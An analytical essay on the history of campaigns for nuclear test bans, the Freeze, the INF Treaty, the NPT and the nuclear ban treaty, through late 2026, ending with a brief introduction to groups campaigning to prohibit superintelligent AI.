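In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, then agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask experts from both sides whether anyone could detect cheating on a test ban. The experts proposed 170 monitoring posts, which they thought would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The day after they made this proposal, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year, and all three countries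 stopped testing that autumn.

Negotiations for a permanent ban on all tests got stuck on inspections. Countries can detect an atmospheric explosion abroad by sampling the air, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In the early 1960s it usually asked for 20 visits a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three, and in the end none. He suspected the inspectors would be spies, and he wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

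A technical mistake made it harder to agree on a test ban. In January 1959 American officials said new data showed that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than previously thought. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists challenged the figures, but the American work was so secret that nobody found the error for years.

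The halt in testing ended in September 1961 despite the campaigning, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months after the Cuban missile crisis. In April 1963 he found Khrushchev angry, because Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections in the belief that this would satisfy the Americans, and it had not. In six hours of conversation, Cousins persuaded him that it had been "an honest misunderstanding". Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for an end to the Cold War, and drafted some of it. Kennedy gave the speech in June.

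In July Khrushchev accepted a treaty that did not cover underground tests and so needed no inspectors. Negotiators finished it in ten days. The treaty, known as the Partial or Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### How much the campaign contributed to the treaty

Some of the best evidence for the campaign's influence comes from private meetings. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a moratorium might help. In 1958 his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said that Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, not the arms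 controllers inside government, had persuaded Kennedy to support the treaty. Wiesner was one of those arms controllers, so he had no obvious reason to credit outsiders. Still, this is only one man's recollection.

Kennedy also had strategic reasons for wanting a test ban. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China from getting them, or at least isolate it. The Soviet government worried about a West German bomb. But a treaty meant only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would have banned underground tests too, since a new nuclear state could use them to develop a bomb. Some of Kennedy's advisers recognised this and thought the treaty was "worth a try" anyway. The treaty omitted underground tests because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on inspections. Public anger about fallout helps explain why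 both still thought the treaty was worth signing.

To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese (2003) write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that the treaty did not impede American or Soviet weapons development but "merely drove it underground", where testing continued for three decades. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Even so, the treaty greatly reduced fallout. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says it also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

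The movement shrank quickly once it had a treaty. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer 1984) reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did by 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up. SANE turned to opposing the Vietnam War, which divided it so badly that Cousins and other leading members resigned in 1967 (EBSCO). The treaty had removed the fallout that people could find in their milk, but both sides went on building more nuclear weapons.

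### The Nuclear Freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, spoke to peace groups that wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. She told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published the following April, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She argued that this would preserve the rough balance between them and make deep cuts possible.

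Support for a nuclear freeze spread quickly. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it in November 1980. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people joined a rally in New York, the largest political rally in American history until then. In referendums that autumn, the freeze won in nine of ten states and in 34 of 37 cities and counties. About 18 million people voted, and 60 per cent of them supported the freeze, according to a summary for the Kroc Institute by David Cortright, a scholar of peace movements who also campaigned in this one. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against, although many supporters did not want a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage.

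The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Amendments had expanded it from 16 lines to 152, and it asked the president only to decide "when and how" to adopt a freeze. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, calls the resolution practically meaningless. The Senate rejected its own version. In 1984 the Democratic Party adopted the freeze as policy and lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan in a landslide. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until 1986.

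Activists did better against particular weapons. The Air Force wanted to move 200 MX missiles, each with up to ten warheads, around a vast area of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities and the Mormon church joined peace groups in opposing the plan. The government gave up on moving the missiles around, and Congress eventually limited the force to 50, with up to 1,500 fewer warheads than planned. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, call an early vote to withhold money from the MX the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme.

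Campaigners also spent years trying to cut off money for nuclear tests. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt and ordered an end to testing after 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure but signed it because its sponsors had attached it to a bill with $500 million for a particle collider in Texas, his home state. Cortright rightly traces this law to Freeze activists. But the Soviet Union had collapsed the year before, so much of the case for testing had disappeared.

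### The missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to install new American cruise and Pershing II missiles there from 1983, while offering talks to limit such weapons. Millions of Europeans protested, many of them against both sides' missiles.

In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. History News Network quotes him later recalling that his Secretary of State had wanted early talks "partly because of concerns in West Germany and European countries", where support for unilateral disarmament was growing. Stan Riveles, a retired American arms negotiator, told the Wilson Center discussion that the administration expected the Soviets to refuse the offer, which he called a ploy to win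 public support for the new missiles. The Soviets refused, and the missiles began arriving in late 1983, although an estimated five million people around the world demonstrated that autumn.

In 1987, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a zero option. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch, which Khrushchev had refused to allow in 1963. The treaty lasted until 2019.

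The protesters had therefore helped to produce an offer that the officials who made it never expected to carry out, and six years later it became a treaty. But they had failed to stop NATO's deployment, which gave NATO something to trade. If they had stopped it in 1983, the Soviet Union might have seen no reason to give up its SS-20s. In 1987 Cortright met members of the German Green Party who were glum about the treaty because they thought their campaign had failed. He told them they should claim the treaty as their own.

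### What changed Reagan's policy

Wittner and Cortright rely heavily on the order of events. In March 1982 two senators announced that they would introduce a freeze resolution. In April Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that officials saw the movement as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. They organised "a huge effort" against it across several government departments. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. All this happened before Gorbachev took office in March 1985, so he cannot have caused the change in Reagan's tone.

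A change of tone is not necessarily a change of policy, however, and other explanations give the movement less credit:

- **Reagan's own views.** Reagan personally feared nuclear war and believed that an arms build-up would force the Soviet Union to negotiate reductions. He may have wanted an agreement all along. But in autumn 1983 he told his Secretary of State that if "arms control remains an issue", he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. That suggests political pressure affected at least his timing.
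- **The build-up.** George Bush said that the Russians "couldn't keep up" with it, and that the Cold War would have continued if the government had listened to the "nuclear freezers", as ZNetwork recalls. The European missiles fit this account fairly well. It is less convincing about why the Soviet Union gave way when it did, since a government under military pressure can also respond by building more.
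- **Soviet weakness and Gorbachev.** The Soviet economy was struggling, which gave any leader a reason to cut military spending. But Gorbachev's predecessors faced much the same economy and did not make his concessions. Cortright acknowledges that the negotiations stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev arrived.

Wittner replies that the movement influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners, and he said his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He was speaking to an American newspaper while seeking good relations with the West, so he may have been flattering his audience. His actions are better evidence. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States, as campaigners had urged.

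There is strong evidence that protest changed what Reagan said, but weaker evidence that it produced the treaties, because they also depended on a new Soviet leader. David Patterson, a former editor of the US government's official diplomatic history, told the Wilson Center discussion that the movement was one of several important factors, which is probably closer to the truth than Wittner's view.

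### Putting numbers on the influence of protest

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) tried to estimate how much protests influenced several technologies, to judge whether protests against AI might work. Each figure in the table is the probability of an event given the protests minus its probability without them, in percentage points.

| Event | Difference made by protest |
|---|---|
| Reagan's shift on nuclear arms | 20–40 |
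| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its bomb programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
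| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe's effective moratorium on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |

These estimates are Harrison's personal judgements. Harrison reports spending only a few hours on each case and having joined several AI protests. Harrison describes Reagan's shift as a move towards a "nuclear freeze", but Reagan opposed a freeze throughout. The estimate makes more sense if it refers to Reagan's general turn towards arms control.

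A difference of 10 points can matter more than it seems. Suppose the treaties had a 20 per cent chance without protest and a 30 per cent chance with it. If protest never made a treaty less likely, it was necessary in a third of the cases where treaties came about (10 ÷ 30). If the chances were 80 and 90 per cent, it was necessary in only a ninth of those cases (10 ÷ 90). Harrison gives the difference but not the two probabilities, so readers cannot work out from the table how much credit protesters deserve for what happened.

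The two estimates for the 1980s are consistent with each other. At the midpoint of each range, protest made Reagan's shift 30 percentage points more likely and the treaties 10 points more likely. If protest affected the treaties only through Reagan, his shift must have made them about 33 points more likely (0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.10), which is plausible. If Wittner is right that protest also influenced Gorbachev, the estimate for the treaties should be higher.

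Protest seems to have influenced national policy more than international agreements. The estimates are higher for Reagan's shift than for the treaties, and higher for national CFC bans than for international rules. Voters can punish their own government but have much less power over the foreign governments that must also agree to a treaty. But Harrison chose cases in which protest might have been influential, so the table cannot show how often protest works.

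### Which demands succeeded

| Demand | Who had to agree | What checking required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop atmospheric tests | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Instruments outside the country | Treaty in 1963 |
| Stop all tests | The same three | Inspectors on Soviet soil | No agreement in 1963 |
| Freeze all new nuclear weapons | The United States and the Soviet Union | Monitoring of factories, test sites and bases | No agreement |
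| Remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe | The United States and the Soviet Union | Inspectors in both countries | Treaty in 1987 |
| Cancel the MX | The United States | Nothing abroad | 50 missiles instead of 200 |
| Give up the British bomb | Britain | Nothing abroad | Britain kept it |

The most successful demands were limited to one kind of test or missile and left each government with plenty of other weapons. CND's demand needed neither inspectors nor foreign agreement, but it would have left Britain with no bomb at all, and the government refused. About 70 per cent of Americans supported the freeze, but that was not enough to achieve it.

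It also helped if governments could check that others were complying. But what they can check depends partly on politics. Gorbachev accepted inspections that Khrushchev had found unacceptable, and the INF Treaty relied on them.

When people could feel the harm, campaigners gained allies who might never have joined a peace movement, such as parents worried about milk and Utah ranchers worried about their land. Atmospheric tests were both the most harmful kind and the easiest to detect, so it is hard to say how much the harm mattered compared with the ease of detection.

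The same features can weaken a movement after it wins. Once tests moved underground, parents had much less reason to campaign, although the danger of nuclear war remained. The Freeze campaign declined for different reasons. Media coverage fell sharply after 1983, and the historian Henry Maar thinks Reagan's re-election did it "irreparable damage". Cortright replies that some disarmament groups reached their largest membership in 1986 and won the vote against testing in 1992. They won partly because they had kept lobbyists in Washington and volunteers in congressional districts. The Freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined group, now called Peace Action, still campaigns for nuclear disarmament.

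## Non-proliferation, prohibition and the goal of zero nuclear weapons

No campaign has come close to abolishing nuclear weapons, but governments have accepted other kinds of restraint. Most have promised never to acquire the weapons, no government has used one in war since 1945, and about half the world's states now support a treaty that outlaws them for everyone.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

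The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire them. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline. About 190 states belong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons.

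The NPT relies on inspection, which the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had thought inadequate on its own. States keep their own enrichment plants, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that no material goes missing. Each state declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could go into a bomb with little further processing, they aim to notice the loss within about a month.

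Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly checked what states chose to declare. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take dust samples that can reveal enrichment. Most treaty members have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

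### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

The 15 to 25 nuclear states that Kennedy feared in 1963 never appeared. By the end of the 1970s there were at most eight, counting India, which had exploded one device, and South Africa, which was only starting to build bombs. There are nine today.

Comparing nine with twenty-five exaggerates what restraint achieved, because many countries that could have built a bomb never wanted one. The political scientist Philipp Bleek counted about thirty states that at least explored the idea. Ten of them built weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up, and the other twenty or so stopped before building any.

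| State | How far it went | What probably stopped it | Relation to the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Researched a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s | Cost, domestic opposition and some expectation of American protection | Joined in 1970, after giving up |
| South Korea | Tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium | American threats to the alliance | Joined in 1975, a year before dropping the purchase |
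| Taiwan | Did secret work in the 1970s and 1980s | American pressure | A member throughout |
| Argentina and Brazil | Built enrichment plants outside full inspection | Civilian rule and the end of their rivalry | Joined in 1995 and 1998, after giving up |
| Ukraine | Inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads, without the launch codes | Money, pressure and security assurances | Joined in 1994 as part of the deal |
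| Libya | Bought centrifuges and a bomb design | Sanctions and talks with the United States and Britain | A member throughout |

The treaty was probably not the main cause in any of these cases. Where a government really wanted a bomb, alliances and pressure mattered more. Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of losing American support has deterred some governments from starting weapons programmes, and programmes that never began are hard to count. This pressure works only on states that depend on the United States, which helps explain why it failed with North Korea.

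Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). States with no interest in a bomb are more likely to join, which can make the treaty look more effective than it is. After trying to correct for this, they still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction can only be approximate, because nobody can observe how much a government secretly wants a bomb.

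Most of the 180 or so states without nuclear weapons have none because they have little interest in them, but that interest depends partly on what their neighbours are doing. Argentina had much less reason to want a bomb once it was confident that Brazil was not building one. In an assurance game like this, a treaty with inspectors helps by showing each state that the others are holding back. On this view, the NPT works more by keeping governments from deciding to seek a bomb than by stopping those already determined to get one. It has done much less for disarmament, as *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) also concludes.

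### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them all up. F. W. de Klerk ordered its six bombs dismantled soon after he became president in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation. Some historians suspect the white government also did not want a black majority government to inherit the bombs.

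South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after it had decided to give up its nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not cause that decision. But membership gave de Klerk a way to prove that the country had disarmed. After he disclosed the programme in 1993, IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's old operating records to work out how much uranium it should have produced, and compared that with what remained. The figures agreed within the margin of error. The government wanted the inspectors to believe it, which helped a great deal.

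North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. It declared that it had extracted plutonium once, about 90 grams, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the inspectors asked to visit two waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in 1993 and agreed in 1994 to shut down its plutonium reactor in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

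Inspectors caught North Korea cheating more than thirteen years before its first test, but enforcement was weak. Any member may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the UN Security Council took no action when North Korea left. China, a neighbour with a veto, opposed sanctions. The 1994 deal did stop the reactor for eight years, a considerable delay for what it cost. North Korea showed that a state could build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave, but no other state has left in more than half a century.

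Later events may have made disarmament less attractive. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022, although it had promised to respect Ukraine's borders in the deal that removed the warheads. Rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew Libya's ruler eight years after he gave up his nuclear programme, and North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

### Eighty-one years without use

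The NPT restricts possession of nuclear weapons, but states that had them also refrained from using them in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, though no treaty prevented it. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral prohibition was much of the reason. She traces what American officials said in private during successive wars. In 1945 hardly any of them questioned whether to use the bomb. In 1953, during the Korean War, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, so they evidently felt constrained by it but did not share it. The United States later lost about 58,000 soldiers in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, though its enemy had none. By the Gulf War of 1991, senior officials had largely ruled out nuclear use from the start.

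Deterrence is a convincing explanation for this restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, because neither could attack the other without risking its own destruction, and so neither needed a moral reason to refrain. It is less convincing for wars against states that could not retaliate in kind. Deterrence may still explain restraint in the Vietnam War, since North Vietnam had the support of the Soviet Union and China, both nuclear powers. That argument does not apply to the Falklands War of 1982, when Argentina seized islands from Britain, a nuclear power, apparently without expecting a nuclear response.

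Another explanation is that nuclear weapons were seldom useful. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon found that nuclear weapons would bring little military advantage in Vietnam, where there were few suitable targets. Colin Powell, the senior American officer during the Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that his staff had studied a nuclear attack on Iraqi divisions in the desert, and that the number of weapons needed put him off the idea.

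If the taboo exists, it is stronger among officials than among the public, whose aversion to nuclear weapons looks more like a practical preference than a prohibition. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

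Luck may also explain part of the record of non-use. If the chance of nuclear use were 3.6 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 5 per cent chance of avoiding it for 81 years (0.964<sup>81</sup> ≈ 0.05). The record makes a much higher yearly risk unlikely, but it cannot show that the risk is small.

Tannenwald's account is most persuasive as a partial explanation of why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. Deterrence kept the superpowers from attacking each other. Elsewhere, the weapons' limited usefulness removed much of the temptation to use them, and in the remaining cases the taboo made using them more politically damaging. Some officials privately wanted to be rid of the taboo, which is good evidence that it was real.

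### A ban without the nuclear powers

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in Australia in 2007, wanted to extend the stigma from using nuclear weapons to having them. The Freeze had needed the two superpowers to agree, and they never did. ICAN worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons and asked them to outlaw the weapons without waiting for the nuclear-armed states. It followed the example of the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which had some influence even on states that did not join them.

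The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only a majority at a UN conference, where no state has a veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty took effect in 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or host those of other states.

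By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or were in the process of joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). They include none of the nine nuclear-armed states and none of the allies that rely on American nuclear protection, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of NATO. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so this one has not legally required anyone to dismantle a warhead. The case for it made by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) therefore depends on its indirect effects.

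One of these is on investors. In January 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, citing changes in society and in international regulation. But governments pay for nuclear weapons out of taxes, and a contractor with a government order can manage without a particular pension fund. Stigma may have made the work less respectable, but there is still plenty of it. ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion* puts the nine states' spending at a record $118.8 billion, 19 per cent more than in 2024. The United States spent over $69 billion of that, more than the other eight combined.

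The effect on allies has been weaker than campaigners hoped. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided two years later not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (Kawasaki, 2026) describes a debate in Japan about revising the country's long-standing refusal to let nuclear weapons onto its territory, in anticipation of a new American cruise missile. Fear of Russia and China seems to matter more to these governments than disapproval from states that do not share that fear. Similarly, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, although landmines have been stigmatized in law for much longer than nuclear weapons.

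The prohibition treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The declaration calls on every other state to join and rejects "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). The members could reach consensus more easily because the governments that believe in deterrence had not joined the treaty.

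ICAN can reasonably argue that five years is too short a trial, since stigma may take generations to work. That may be true, but it makes the strategy hard to test. No state has left an American or Russian nuclear alliance to join the treaty, and no nuclear-armed government has cited the treaty as a reason to cut its arsenal. Either would be an early sign of success.

### Whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable

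Suppose the stigma eventually worked and all nine nuclear states dismantled their weapons. Thomas Schelling, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict and cooperation, doubted that this would make the world safer. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he argued that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis" because people would still know how to build the bomb. A dozen or so countries would therefore keep plans to rebuild quickly and to destroy their rivals' facilities first. In a serious dispute, each would fear that another had already started rebuilding. Each would also have a reason to start early, because the first to finish a few bombs could threaten everyone else or attack the plants where they were catching up.

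Cheating becomes more valuable as arsenals shrink. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter to a rival with 1,500, but they would give their owner a monopoly if every other country had disarmed.

How dangerous this would be depends largely on timing. Suppose every state needs *T* months to rebuild, and others notice an attempt after *d* months and immediately begin their own. The cheat then has a monopoly for *d* months, and the others have *T* − *d* months between noticing and the first bomb in which to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. If rebuilding takes 24 months and detection takes 3, they have 21 months to respond. If rebuilding takes only 4 months, they have one. And if detection takes longer than rebuilding, they learn of the attempt when the bomb already exists. (Breakout from an agreement on AI would raise the same question of timing.)

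In Schelling's nervous world, *T*, the time needed to rebuild nuclear weapons, is short because every state stays ready to rebuild as insurance. Governments could lengthen *T* by dismantling their enrichment plants or putting them under international ownership. But each would agree to that only if it trusted the others to do the same, and countries with large civilian nuclear industries could still rebuild faster than the rest.

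George Perkovich and James Acton had already considered this danger in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008). They accept that the nuclear powers would not give up their last weapons under present conditions. The powers would first have to ease the disputes most likely to cause a war between them, develop much better inspections and agree on how to deal with violators, which the Security Council veto makes difficult. Perkovich and Acton think the ability to rebuild could reassure nervous states enough to disarm but could also set off the race Schelling feared, so governments would have to manage that ability as part of disarmament.

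This is a good answer to the claim that zero could never be stable. Schelling imagines today's rivals without their weapons, whereas Perkovich and Acton imagine rivals who have already settled enough of their disputes to agree on disarmament. But Perkovich and Acton thereby concede much of his point for the present. If abolition has to wait for better relations among the great powers, campaigners who want it soon must first campaign for those better relations.

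Other abolitionists draw the opposite conclusion from Schelling's premise. Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild would deter cheating, because a state that broke the agreement would know that its rivals would soon have bombs too. Schell called this "weaponless deterrence". It works if rivals can rebuild before the cheat gains much from its head start, and if their plants can survive an attack. Whether Schelling is right depends on almost the same facts.

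Schelling's argument is also more about how likely a nuclear war would be than how bad it would be. A war between states that had just rebuilt a few bombs each could kill millions, but a war with today's arsenals could kill far more. If a war with today's arsenals killed a hundred times as many people, war in a disarmed world would have to be a hundred times as likely for the expected number of deaths to be the same. Frequent nuclear crises in a disarmed world would therefore not be enough to prove Schelling's case, although this does not show that zero is safer, since nobody knows either probability.

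### Where nuclear restraint stands in December 2026

The nuclear powers are moving away from zero. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied the breach and promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did so first, but it abandoned that promise in August 2025.

That left New START, a 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts that the US State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. So the limits largely held for a time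 without inspections, perhaps because neither side expected to gain much by breaking them.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, 2026). President Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. President Trump first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and on the day of expiry he said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Liang (2026) sets out the American objections in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The treaty did not cover Russia's short-range weapons, in which Russia has a large advantage, and did not include China. China refuses to negotiate until the two larger powers have made cuts.

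Some restraint outlasted New START. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect its limits as long as the United States did. Each side has a practical reason to wait. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for the treaty, warned senators that if the United States began a race to load extra warheads onto missiles, Russia could do it faster. But Russia's promise is informal and nobody inspects compliance, so it could end without notice.

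Talks had not begun by the autumn. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source in August who said that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they repeated Reagan's formula about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no date for it and announced no arms control talks.

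The NPT is under strain. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and they must all consent to a final document. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one, and the last agreed document dates from 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers, which resisted serious discussion of disarmament. The two accounts are compatible, since a dispute over Iran can block a document that the nuclear powers have already weakened.

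*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) quotes the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong. The failure changed nobody's legal obligations, no member left, and Elbahtimy (2026) writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the delegates came remarkably close to agreement. Inspections in Iran are a more immediate problem. According to Arete News, the IAEA has said it can no longer account continuously for Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran says that war made inspections impossible. The treaty reassures states by showing them what their rivals are doing, so it loses much of its value when inspectors cannot check.

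It is also uncertain whether nuclear testing will resume. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid all nuclear explosions, including those underground, but it cannot take effect until every state on a specified list ratifies it. The United States and China never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea has openly carried out a nuclear explosion this century, most recently in 2017. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025, and that Trump accused Russia and China of already doing so, which both deny. At the end of August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still described resumption as a danger to avoid and warned that one country's test could lead others to follow.

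## The campaign to ban superintelligence

Nuclear weapons already existed by the time people campaigned against them in large numbers. The campaign against superintelligence began before anyone had built it, so campaigners can still hope to prevent it from ever being built. But they can't cite harm comparable to Hiroshima or milk contaminated by fallout, although there have recently been some alarming incidents involving AI companies.

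### Who campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit founded in 2014, is the richest of the campaign groups. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens that it valued at about $665 million. FLI organises open letters, lobbies governments and funds research. ControlAI, based in London, concentrates on legislators. Its staff brief them individually and ask them to support its demands in public. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), ControlAI's founder urges governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

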